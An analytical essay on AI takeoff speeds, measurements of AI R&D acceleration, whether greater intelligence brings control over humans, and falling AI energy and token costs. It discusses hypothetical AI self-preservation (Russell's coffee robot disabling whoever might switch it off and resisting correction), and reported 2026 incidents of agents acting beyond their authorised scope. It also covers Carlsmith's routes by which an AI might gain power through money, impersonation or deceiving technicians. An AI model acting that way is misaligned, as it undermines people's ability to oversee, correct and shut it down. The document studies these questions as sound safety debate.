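Less of this knowledge may be public in future. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used AI in research and development (R&D). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If leading developers keep their results to themselves, rivals will repeat more of their mistakes.

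### Starting with human culture

Human writing gives a model access to culture from the start. A model that can predict the next step in a recipe for bitter cassava has learned part of a procedure that took South Americans many generations to develop. It has more to learn from than any person could read, so it doesn't face the start-up problem. Shulman notes that developers routinely train models on the internet, published books and huge collections of computer code.

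Writing leaves out much of what people know. The Hadza make good bows without being able to explain all the mechanics, and the best hunters know signs and habits that nobody has written down. Text also contains mistakes, and learning to predict it doesn't by itself teach a model which passages are wrong.

Models' limited ability to learn from experience is a more serious gap. A model's adjustable numbers generally stay fixed during inference, so if it finds a solution for one user, the next user's copy doesn't have it. The model can write notes for later copies to read, and developers can add successful attempts to the next model's training data. But most of what the copies work out each day is lost, as early toolmakers' improvements were when they died.

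Machines can produce some of their own new experience. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games and learned by playing against itself, so it always had an opponent of equal strength. Similarly, Shulman expected AI systems to write programming problems, along with tests that show whether a solution works. This approach needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. Go and programming have one, but it may take decades to learn whether a new marriage custom or a new direction for research works.

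Henrich's first doubt about AI as a collective brain is that it would lose chance meetings and copying errors. He told Patel about a study that tracked mobile phones in Silicon Valley and found that companies cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Such meetings bring together people who know different things. Copies of a single model all contain the same information, so a million of them might add fewer ideas than a million people would.

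Henrich also worries that a very uniform system might have too few shocks. Bad weather, economic crises, wars and pandemics force people to change what they do, and bring in information they would not have looked for. Copying can also be too faithful. Patel imagined copying a successful company's whole working culture a thousand times, and Henrich replied that what works now may not work in ten years, when conditions have changed.

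Producing variants looks easy, but choosing among them is harder. Henrich agreed that people could keep many different versions of a system, and developers can already train models differently or have one model try many answers. When Patel suggested that models' false statements might be a form of creativity, Henrich said that perhaps nobody had yet learned to harness them. With cassava, the selection came through the health of the families who ate it. Other changes are harder to judge. Henrich argues that a branch of Christianity gave Europe its small monogamous families, with large effects on how those societies worked. He isn't sure an AI would have thought of that change, and even if it had, no quick test could have shown that the idea was good.

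### Whether progress should be smooth

These differences have led to a dispute about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest abilities to transforming the world. Human power grew very quickly by the standards of evolution. Whether AI's power will also grow quickly depends on why human power did.

In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues for a more continuous path. He thinks evolution had not been selecting for what made humans powerful, and Ngo quotes his argument about chimpanzees at length. Chimpanzees were under little selection for science, technology or passing on culture, so selection hardly favored simple changes that might have made them much better at all three. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of sharing knowledge goes to the group. Once circumstances changed and these abilities began to help individuals,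 they could improve very fast.

Developers want useful systems from the beginning. If a simple change would make a model much more useful, they have a reason to look for it now, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily. He doesn't expect every property to change smoothly. A process can make steady progress on what it selects for while other properties change abruptly, which he says happens often in human technology. According to Ngo, the takeoff Christiano expects is continuous but still much faster than in any mainstream view.

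Ngo finds the argument plausible but far from convincing. He assigns only a 30% probability to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement, and cites the field's dismissal of neural networks after *Perceptrons*. Training may also do little to develop important skills that are hard to measure, much as natural selection did little to develop culture in chimpanzees, because developers train models on what they can measure and hope that other abilities follow. Other abilities did follow when OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text.

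If good ideas become more powerful with more compute, an idea that researchers miss for ten years while compute grows will have a larger effect than if they had found it earlier. The image-recognition result of 2012 fits this pattern, though it was one result in one field.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares predicts a "sharp left turn". He expects that some AI will eventually become good at physics, bioengineering and psychology all at once, far outside anything it met in training, and that its developers' attempts to control its goals will fail at the same time. As a precedent, he points out that humans went to the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He adds that the airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity achieved by living things rose steeply after our species appeared.

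The Moon landing is good evidence that a general ability can reach far beyond the tasks that produced it, but weaker evidence that this happens suddenly. *Homo sapiens* existed for about 300,000 years before anyone built an aeroplane, and the knowledge needed to build one accumulated over many generations of people with much the same brains. Soares mentions the reply that culture, rather than a leap in individual intelligence, explains human success, but chooses not to argue against it. He also admits that sceptics may see little new evidence for his prediction until it is too late.

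Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a detailed version of the cultural reply. An animal's brain changes constantly as it learns, but almost all of that learning is lost when it dies. Natural selection adjusts the genes only once per generation. Pope assumes the brain updates twice per second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion times. If culture preserved one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On his account, humans became powerful quickly because they found a way to pass on learning that every other species lost at death.

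He argues that AI has no comparable reserve. Developers put most of their compute into training one large model, whereas evolution in effect spread it over billions of short lives. Developers usually start each new model from scratch, but this wastes little compute. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, reusing all the compute from every earlier model would add only about 11%. He thinks that takeoff could still be fast if AIs help with AI research or seek out new training data for themselves, but that neither would follow the human pattern or produce as large a jump.

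Pope's explanation is convincing about the importance of culture but too simple about its timing. Other animals also pass on some learned behaviour, so death alone can't explain why the reserve stayed unused. The start-up problem explains this better. Human power also rose sharply with farming and industry, long after people had begun to accumulate knowledge, and this probably had more to do with population and climate. AI may have a reserve that Pope didn't consider. Millions of copies of a model can work on real problems and keep almost nothing of what they learn. If developers could combine that experience, the gain could be large, although nobody knows how much of it would be new.

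Pope concludes that there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since their causes never match exactly. The objection seems right. Human evolution can still be an example of how gaining a missing ingredient suddenly makes existing abilities valuable, even if AI lacks a different ingredient.

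### What current measurements show

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon had been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. This is very fast, but a steady doubling is closer to what Christiano expected than to a sudden leap.

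Equal steps on the time-horizon scale do not always mean equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A jump on the chart could reflect the choice of scale more than a change in the pace of progress.

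*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of publicly available models. It added much longer tasks and more tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where software can check the result.

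Developers can select directly for code that passes its tests, and progress in coding has been steady. They can select for good judgement only indirectly, much as evolution selected only indirectly for culture in chimpanzees. By Christiano's reasoning, a sudden change would therefore be least surprising in judgement, although the current weakness of AI judgement doesn't mean that one is coming.

AI progress appears slower in real work than in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on OpenAI's internal use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart. Naam thinks tests favour clear-cut tasks because software can mark them. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, and four months is a short period for judging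 a trend.

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined data on released and unreleased models, looked at staffing and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index that combines many tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

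Different choices of data give different answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), notes that a single jump followed by a return to the old rate could explain the results from the public models alone. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on models that outsiders can't test.

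Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would speed up much less, because people who finish one task faster often have to wait for another to finish.

A doubling of pace is tiny next to the hundred-thousandfold difference in Pope's calculation, but it resembles the feedback he described, in which AI speeds up AI research. Whether such feedback keeps growing depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where the reaction doubled every two minutes. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction would have died out if that average had been slightly below one.

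Shulman thinks AI research could be well above that threshold. He told Patel that over one long period, the computing a dollar could buy rose a millionfold, while the research effort needed to keep improving it rose only 18-fold, or about twenty doublings of computing for four of effort. If computers could do the research, each doubling would supply more additional labour than the next one required. Shulman adds that any other input the research needs could become a bottleneck. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about this. It found the models weakest at judgement, so if people still have to decide which research is worth doing, their time could become the bottleneck.

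## Whether greater intelligence brings control

According to the gorilla argument, machines could take control if AI research keeps accelerating until they outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion. That depends on whether greater intelligence is enough to gain control.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

If intelligence generally brought control, the most intelligent animals in each habitat should control the rest. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* tests this with chimpanzees, which live alongside leopards and, in places, lions. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than either, but they don't reshape the forest for their own purposes or decide what happens to leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them. The post is described in its own text as "underinformed musings", but it is right that leopards hunt chimpanzees.

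Leopards hunted hominins. At Swartkrans in South Africa, palaeontologists found the skull of a young *Paranthropus* with two holes that match a leopard's canine teeth. Its species had a somewhat larger brain than a chimpanzee's, but that evidently didn't keep it safe from leopards or give it control over them.

Like Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice, this counts against the idea that each increase in intelligence brings a bit more control. One weakness of the comparison is that chimpanzees would gain little from controlling leopards beyond their own safety.

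The post concludes that some qualitative difference separates humans from other animals, and that a similar one might or might not separate AI from humans. Readers who replied disagreed about what sets humans apart. One suggested weapons better than any animal's teeth or claws, another shelter and stored food, and several the accumulation of knowledge. The first two also depend on accumulated knowledge, since people learn from one another how to make bows and granaries. On this evidence, machines could be much more intelligent than people and have no more power over them than chimpanzees have over leopards, or they could cross a threshold like the one humans crossed and gain that power.

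### What else human control required

Humans had several advantages besides individual intelligence, and AI systems have some of them already.

| What humans had | Whether AI has it | Whether AI could acquire it or do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Only where people connect it to robots or other equipment | Could do without hands if people act for it |
| Language | Yes | Already acquired, from human writing |
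| Cooperation in large groups | In part, since copies can exchange messages | Could acquire it if the copies share an aim |
| Self-sufficient reproduction | No | Would need automated mines, factories and power stations |
| A drive to survive and expand | Not from natural selection | Might do without it, if other goals have the same effect |

Early humans needed hands because they had no other way to make tools. Someone who can give orders needs hands much less. Franklin Roosevelt couldn't walk unaided, but he commanded the US armed forces through most of the Second World War because millions of people followed his orders. Carlsmith lists ways an AI might get people to act for it, including acquiring money, impersonating someone and making people more reliant on it. A machine without a body therefore needs either robots or people who cooperate, whether or not those people know they are helping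 a machine.

Humans took a long time to develop large-scale cooperation, and they still have to deal with cheats and rivals. Copies of an AI model can communicate almost instantly, but that doesn't give them a common purpose. Two copies can work for opposite sides in a lawsuit, each following its own client's instructions. Whether a million copies behave like one organisation or a million separate employees depends on how people train and instruct them, and on whether the model has goals that persist from one task to another.

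AI is furthest from being able to reproduce on its own. A small band of hunter-gatherers could find its own food, make all its own tools and raise the next generation. An AI model can copy its software in minutes, but only onto a computer that people have built and supplied with power.

### The wish to dominate

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the last row of the table is enough to defeat the gorilla argument. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador say that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history as violent, social primates. They argue that intelligence is a means of achieving goals and doesn't supply any. Animals have survival instincts because they evolved by natural selection. AI systems have no such history, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set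 for it".

LeCun and Zador use examples from other intelligent animals to argue that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans, which live mostly alone, don't seek dominance either. LeCun and Zador add that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

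Intelligence and the wish for status are separate. But the examples used to show this are about rank within a species, while the gorilla argument is about power over another species. People cleared forests because they wanted farmland, timber and minerals, and gorillas lost their habitat as a result. Gorillas would be no safer if humans had no interest in status but still wanted the land.

The Decoder reports LeCun's view that AI is not designed to fight for the same resources as humans and would live in symbiosis with them. Yet computers already need land and electricity that people could use for something else, so AI and humans could still compete. LeCun has also compared future AI to a politician's staff, who are often cleverer than their boss and mostly don't want the job. That is true of most staff, but Stalin rose to power from an administrative post that let him decide who got which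 position.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell replied to LeCun that a machine can have a reason to resist people without any instinct for survival or power. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves their 2019 exchange on Facebook. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

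Russell describes a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would disable that person. Let the robot score 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and let *q* be the probability that the person switches it off. Its expected scores are:

Leave the person alone: 1 − q

Press the button: 1

The robot does better by pressing the button whenever *q* is above zero. A chance of interference and an objective that counts only coffee are enough to give it this incentive, even without hatred or ambition.

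LeCun replies that nobody competent would build such an objective. Designers could add a penalty *c* for harming the person, and then the robot presses the button only if *q*, the chance of being switched off, is greater than *c*. If the chance is 1% and the penalty is 0.05, the robot leaves the person alone. He adds that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers can correct an objective when problems appear. He also argues that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power.

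A penalty for harming people works for the danger its designers thought of, but it would not rule out a robot that nobody can switch off. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could simply put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch, and Russell answered that he wants to avoid that too. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there are too many such exceptions to write each one into an objective. Correcting the objective later may not be easy either, because a machine that pursues its present goal has a reason to stop people from changing it.

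LeCun's point about the coffee holds for tasks that end, but it doesn't help much with a goal such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, the example that began the debate. LeCun had also mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximising clicks once the harm became apparent. Russell replied that this proved his point, since the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Facebook did correct the objective, as LeCun said was possible, but only after the system had been in use for years.

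Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who moderated, thought the two sides might disagree mainly about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell did not.

In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope on real computer systems. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun told Fortune he had "zero concerns" about these incidents. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and blamed "horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. If he is right, the incidents aren't evidence of a machine that wants power for its own sake. Nor do they show that an AI could keep power against organised human resistance. But a system that breaks into other people's computers while doing its assigned task is a fair example of what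 Russell warned about. The incidents also weaken LeCun's 2019 assurance that people wouldn't be so stupid as to build a car without brakes.

### What Russell's reply assumes about goals

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that people often assume too quickly that an agent will pursue power because power would help it reach its goals. Unlike the coffee robot, which has only one goal, agents usually have several and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. A stolen fortune would help most people do most of what they want, but hardly anyone tries to steal one. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that an AI cared so little about the consequences that it would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to gain power.

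This is a serious gap in the simple version of the reply. But having several goals doesn't guarantee restraint, because the other goals must also be strong enough. Many people care about gorillas, yet people still cut down the forests where gorillas live.

Carlsmith expects power-seeking from a system that makes plans, understands what power over people would allow it to do, and has some objective its designers didn't intend. But he also imagines an AI running an electricity grid that wrongly sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, and that might never consider plans that involve seizing more control. Training could produce such a system by discouraging power-seeking wherever developers can see it. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard to rely on, because the system would have to understand that more power would help and consistently ignore that.

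He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, rewarding hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them. The hiders nevertheless learned to lock blocks in place as barricades, and then to take away the ramps that seekers used to climb over them. So training can teach a system to take control of resources that it gets no direct reward for controlling. This result is easy to overinterpret, because the game made blocks and ramps very useful and nothing in training discouraged the players from taking them.

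Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because one often can't tell which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. A large bank balance is more useful than an army for some purposes and less useful for others. Instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. If so, a system's good behaviour while it is weak is limited evidence of how it would behave in a much stronger position.

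Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, objects to the view that intelligence means maximising something. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he points to experiments from 1969 in which the psychologist Amos Tversky found that people sometimes preferred Y to X and Z to Y, but X to Z. No single score could rank the options that way. Agüera y Arcas argues that animals and companies don't maximise a single quantity either, because they must balance needs that can't replace one another. For example, an animal needs food, but it would die if it kept eating after it was full.

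Living things may well not be perfect maximisers, but that doesn't remove the danger. Humans have many competing needs and, as Tversky's experiments showed, inconsistent preferences, yet they became dominant and now control the gorillas. A machine wouldn't have to be a perfect maximiser to become dominant either.

These objections do not settle how large the risk is. TurnTrout, in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, complains that the participants in 2019 did not address one another's arguments. He thinks they should have discussed how likely it is that power-seeking would be the best strategy, or that training would teach it, given their beliefs about the goals an AI might have. Russell proved that some goals lead to power-seeking. How often real training produces such goals is a question about machine learning, and comparisons with gorillas and orangutans do not help answer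 it.

### Whether the human leap can happen twice

Even an AI that sought power would need a large enough advantage to get it. The writer Magnus Vinding doubts that machines could ever be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, he argues that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Humans went from having neither to having both, and he thinks such a step can't be repeated. Physicists can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately. A more intelligent machine could refine the predictions, but that would be a much smaller change than developing physics in the first place.

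Vinding adds that AI needn't be as mysterious to us as human politics is to a chimpanzee. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Humans can reason about minds in general, including minds more capable than their own.

He also questions the common view that all humans fall within a narrow range of intelligence, with far more room above them than below. In chess, ratings run from about 300 for an early beginner to a record of 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, and estimates put perfect play at around 3,600. By this measure, the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. Computers took over forty years, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices to beating the world champion.

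The same ratings show why a small gap might be enough. If one player's rating is *d* points below the other's, the expected score per game is:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Magnus Carlsen at his best would be 718 Elo points below perfect play, so he would expect to score about 1.6 points in a hundred games against it, counting draws as half. The loser of a contest for control would take little comfort in the winner being only slightly closer to perfection. Understanding how an opponent works doesn't guarantee a good result either, since the engineers who write chess programs know how they work and still lose to them.

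A stronger objection to Vinding is that differences of degree can decide who controls whom, even between people of equal intelligence. In 1898, at Omdurman in Sudan, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and artillery killed about 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost fewer than 50 of its own. Both sides had language, writing, farming and firearms, so they were not separated by anything Vinding would call a step from zero to one. The Anglo-Egyptian side had better weapons and transport, and Britain went on to dominate Sudan for more than half a century.

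Machines might open a gap of that kind in several ways. Developers can copy a trained AI far faster than anyone can train a human expert. One system could also be an expert in every field, as a reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out, and so notice that a result in chemistry solves a long-standing problem in medicine. Another reader illustrates the effect of speed by imagining someone who wakes for only one day a month. After twelve days awake, a year would have passed, and the sleeper would be overwhelmed by what had changed. People would be in the same position among machines that thought thirty times faster.

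The world limits how much faster thinking helps. Let *w* be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for physical events, such as a crop growing or a factory going up, and let machines do the rest *s* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If a project spends 10% of its time waiting and machines think a thousand times faster than people, the project goes about ten times faster, but only twice as fast if waiting takes half the time. Running many experiments at once would speed up some projects, but not one that depends on a single long experiment. Software and mathematics involve little waiting, so machines could pull far ahead of people in those fields before they had much effect on farming or construction.

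A gap in knowledge also gives machines power only if people can't use the knowledge themselves. When an AI discovers a better battery and its owner publishes the design, everyone becomes more capable. Vinding's argument is most convincing against the scenario he thinks the chimpanzee analogy makes people overestimate, in which one machine suddenly overtakes the world through its individual intelligence. LeCun takes a similar view. He told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI will advance gradually across many fields, and that today's systems aren't clever enough to control humanity, according to a report on the Korean news site inews24 (Park, 2026). A gradual advance could still end in a large gap, but people would have more time to notice it and respond.

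### Dependence instead of takeover

Agüera y Arcas thinks it is a mistake to expect AI to take over. He places AI among the major evolutionary transitions, a term from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In such a transition, things that used to reproduce separately combine into something larger that can reproduce only as a whole. The parts specialise, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. The mitochondria that power our cells, for example, descend from free-living bacteria. Agüera y Arcas describes the Industrial Revolution as a similar partnership between people and engines, and AI as one between people and electronics.

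He traces much of the fear of AI to our history as apes, for whom rank decided who ate and mated first. He argues that rank makes little sense between species, and asks whether farmers control wheat or wheat controls farmers, who must work all year to look after it. He admits that AI differs from wheat because it can model human behaviour, including jealousy and attempts to control others. But he says AI systems aren't competing with us for food or mates, and they rely on people, crops and human culture even more than we do.

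This usefully corrects the assumption that one side must replace the other, but one side can still dominate another that it depends on. People depend on chickens for food and also decide how every farmed chicken lives and dies. Agüera y Arcas himself says that chickens crammed into factory farms aren't winners just because there are so many of them. Mitochondria are also a discouraging model for the weaker partner, because they have lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own.

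What dependence does is make conflict expensive. Maynard Smith and George Price showed how this can restrain even selfish animals, in a model from 1973 called the Hawk-Dove game. Two equally strong animals meet over something worth *V*. Hawks fight until one is injured, at a cost of *C*, and doves back down if attacked. Two doves share. When *p* is the proportion of hawks, the average payoffs are:

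Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

In the hawk-dove model of animals competing for a prize, hawks fight and doves back down when attacked. The two strategies do equally well when the fraction of hawks is *p* = *V/C*, where *V* is the value of the prize and *C* is the harm from an injury. If *C* is five times *V*, only 20% of animals will be hawks, and two hawks will meet in just 4% of encounters. If *C* is less than *V*, being a hawk is always the better strategy. Humans and machines wouldn't be equally strong, so the percentages don't carry over, but peace in this model depends on how harmful fighting is. An AI would lose a great deal in a war with people if it needed them to keep it running, and less if it didn't.

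At present AI needs people for everything physical. The most advanced chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, which rely on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, using parts from thousands of suppliers. Data centres also need electricity, cooling and repairs. If 10% of an AI's chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, half would have failed after about six and a half years. LeCun similarly argued in the debate that size and physical needs leave even a superintelligent machine open to attack, and that a virus can kill a person without being intelligent.

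How long AI will need human workers depends more on robotics than on intelligence. To do without them, machines would have to mine and refine materials, build and repair factories, and run power stations. No one has automated that whole chain, and it is hard to estimate when anyone will. Better AI could speed this up by designing better robots, but people would have to build the first of them.

An AI could also control people while still depending on them. Dictators depend on farmers, engineers and soldiers but still decide what happens to them, because each person finds it safer or more profitable to cooperate. An AI could likewise pay technicians to maintain it, or deceive them about what they were maintaining. Its dependence on human labour gives people power over it only if they can recognise a problem and act together.

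Depending on AI could weaken people's position even while they still make every chip it runs on. Agüera y Arcas notes that a weapon that destroyed electronics would not have been a catastrophe for the United States in 1924, when only half of homes had electricity. Today it would disable water pumps, farms and transport, and many people would die. If hospitals and food supplies come to rely on AI in the same way, switching it off could do more immediate harm than leaving it on.

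## What falling energy costs do for machine intelligence

AI systems depend on people for electricity as well as for chips. If cheaper or richer food helped hominins grow larger brains, cheaper energy might likewise bring more machine intelligence. But "falling energy costs" can mean that electricity gets cheaper, that chips use less energy for each calculation, or that a task needs fewer calculations. These multiply together:

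energy cost per task = p × e × n

Here *p* is the price of a kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity, *e* is the energy a chip uses per calculation, in kWh, and *n* is the number of calculations the task takes. Halving any of them halves the energy cost. The task also needs chips, buildings and staff, so its full cost is:

cost per task = (p × e × n) + (h × n) + other costs

where *h* is the cost of hardware per calculation. Cheaper electricity reduces only the first term. Needing fewer calculations reduces the first two terms together, so it can save far more.

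### Energy's share of the bill

A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 0.48 kWh a day, or about 410 kilocalories. Over 20 years it uses 3.5 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $350 as electricity at $0.10 per kWh. The same energy costs more as food, but raising a child in a rich country costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and very little of that money goes toward feeding the brain. For hominins, the same 410 kilocalories were a serious burden because somebody had to find them every day.

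Suppose a machine draws 1 kW, roughly what one of Nvidia's B200 chips draws at full load, and rents for $2.50 an hour with electricity included. At $0.10 per kWh, its electricity costs $0.10 an hour, or 4% of the rent. Halving the price of power would cut the cost by 2%, and free electricity would cut it by 4%. The rent is an assumption, since prices vary with the chip and the contract, and cooling adds to the power draw. But even if the machine drew 1.5 kW and rented for $2 an hour, halving the power price would save less than 4%.

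Figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) also support this. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which would cost about $49 billion at $0.10 per kWh. Five technology companies made over $400 billion of capital investments that year. The comparison is rough, because equipment lasts several years and not all of the investment went into data centres, but the electricity figure also includes data centres that do no AI work.

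### Trends in electricity, chips and software

Electricity once got steadily cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article from the research institute Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 54 times as fast as the price of electricity did in the century up to 1973. If this compares exponential rates, the price of electricity fell by a little under 5% a year, halving about every 15 years. That trend no longer holds, at least in the United States, where the average retail price rose from about 10.6 cents per kWh in 2020 to 13 cents in 2024, roughly in line with inflation.

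Data centres can raise or lower electricity prices. In a region with spare power plants, a large, steady customer spreads the fixed costs over more sales, which can lower the average price. The same customer may force utilities to build more capacity where supply is tight, and prices can then rise. The IEA sees a particular risk with data centres because developers build them faster than utilities can add capacity, and nobody knows in advance how much of that capacity they will use.

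Chips have improved faster. According to Nvidia's specifications, its 2020 A100 chip could do about 0.8 trillion calculations per joule, and its B200, announced in 2024, can do about 2.25 trillion at the same precision. That is an improvement of about 30% a year, or a 23% annual fall in *e*. These are peak figures, and chips in ordinary use achieve less. Newer chips can also work with less precise numbers, which saves more energy if the model still performs well with them.

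Hardware costs per calculation have fallen at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. If the two figures cover the same models, a unit of training compute has become 30% cheaper each year.

The biggest savings come from needing fewer calculations. Developers do this with better training data, small models trained to imitate larger ones, and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each word. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate this software progress. They looked at open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep prices close to costs. For the best-value open-weight models, the price of reaching a given test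 score fell about 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by the annual improvement in hardware left a factor of just over 3.

In that division, Gundlach and colleagues mistakenly treat hardware costs as falling by 30% a year. In the source they cite, performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which means that costs fall by 23%. Correcting this would raise the software factor to about 3.5, a change much smaller than the width of their confidence intervals.

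The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If chips account for a factor of 1.3, the rest would have to come from an almost eightfold reduction in calculations, or from keeping chips busier so they waste less power. This is well above the estimate from open-weight models, though the two cover different tasks and periods. In both, software matters much more than chips, and the price of electricity hardly matters.

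### Why the price estimates disagree

Customers see only prices, not these quantities. Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling range from 7% to 99.9% a year, partly because studies hold different things constant.

AI companies usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and found that an existing model's price per token fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But that misses what happens when a better model arrives at the same price. Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from its scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks, and fitted an equation of this form:

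log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effects track how the price per token changes for a constant level of capability. By this measure, prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so buyers got more capability for their money only because new models were better.

The 40% estimate depends on how Zhu measures capability. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that models may have seen the questions during training. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated fall to 29% a year and left no clear evidence that prices had fallen at all. This is possible because the estimate depends on how far apart models are in measured capability, as well as on their order. All of the fall came in 2025, and Zhu found no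 further decline in the first seven months of 2026.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that the price per token halves every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These are annual falls of 47% and 36%, close to Zhu's estimate. Du also reports a 600-fold fall between 2020 and 2026, but halving every 1.10 years for six years would give only about a 44-fold fall. The larger number probably also reflects a move to cheaper kinds of model.

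Studies of the cheapest way to reach a fixed score find much faster declines. Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across other tests and scores, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. But the price per answer may not fall as much as the price per token, because "reasoning" models often use ten times as many tokens to write out long chains of intermediate steps.

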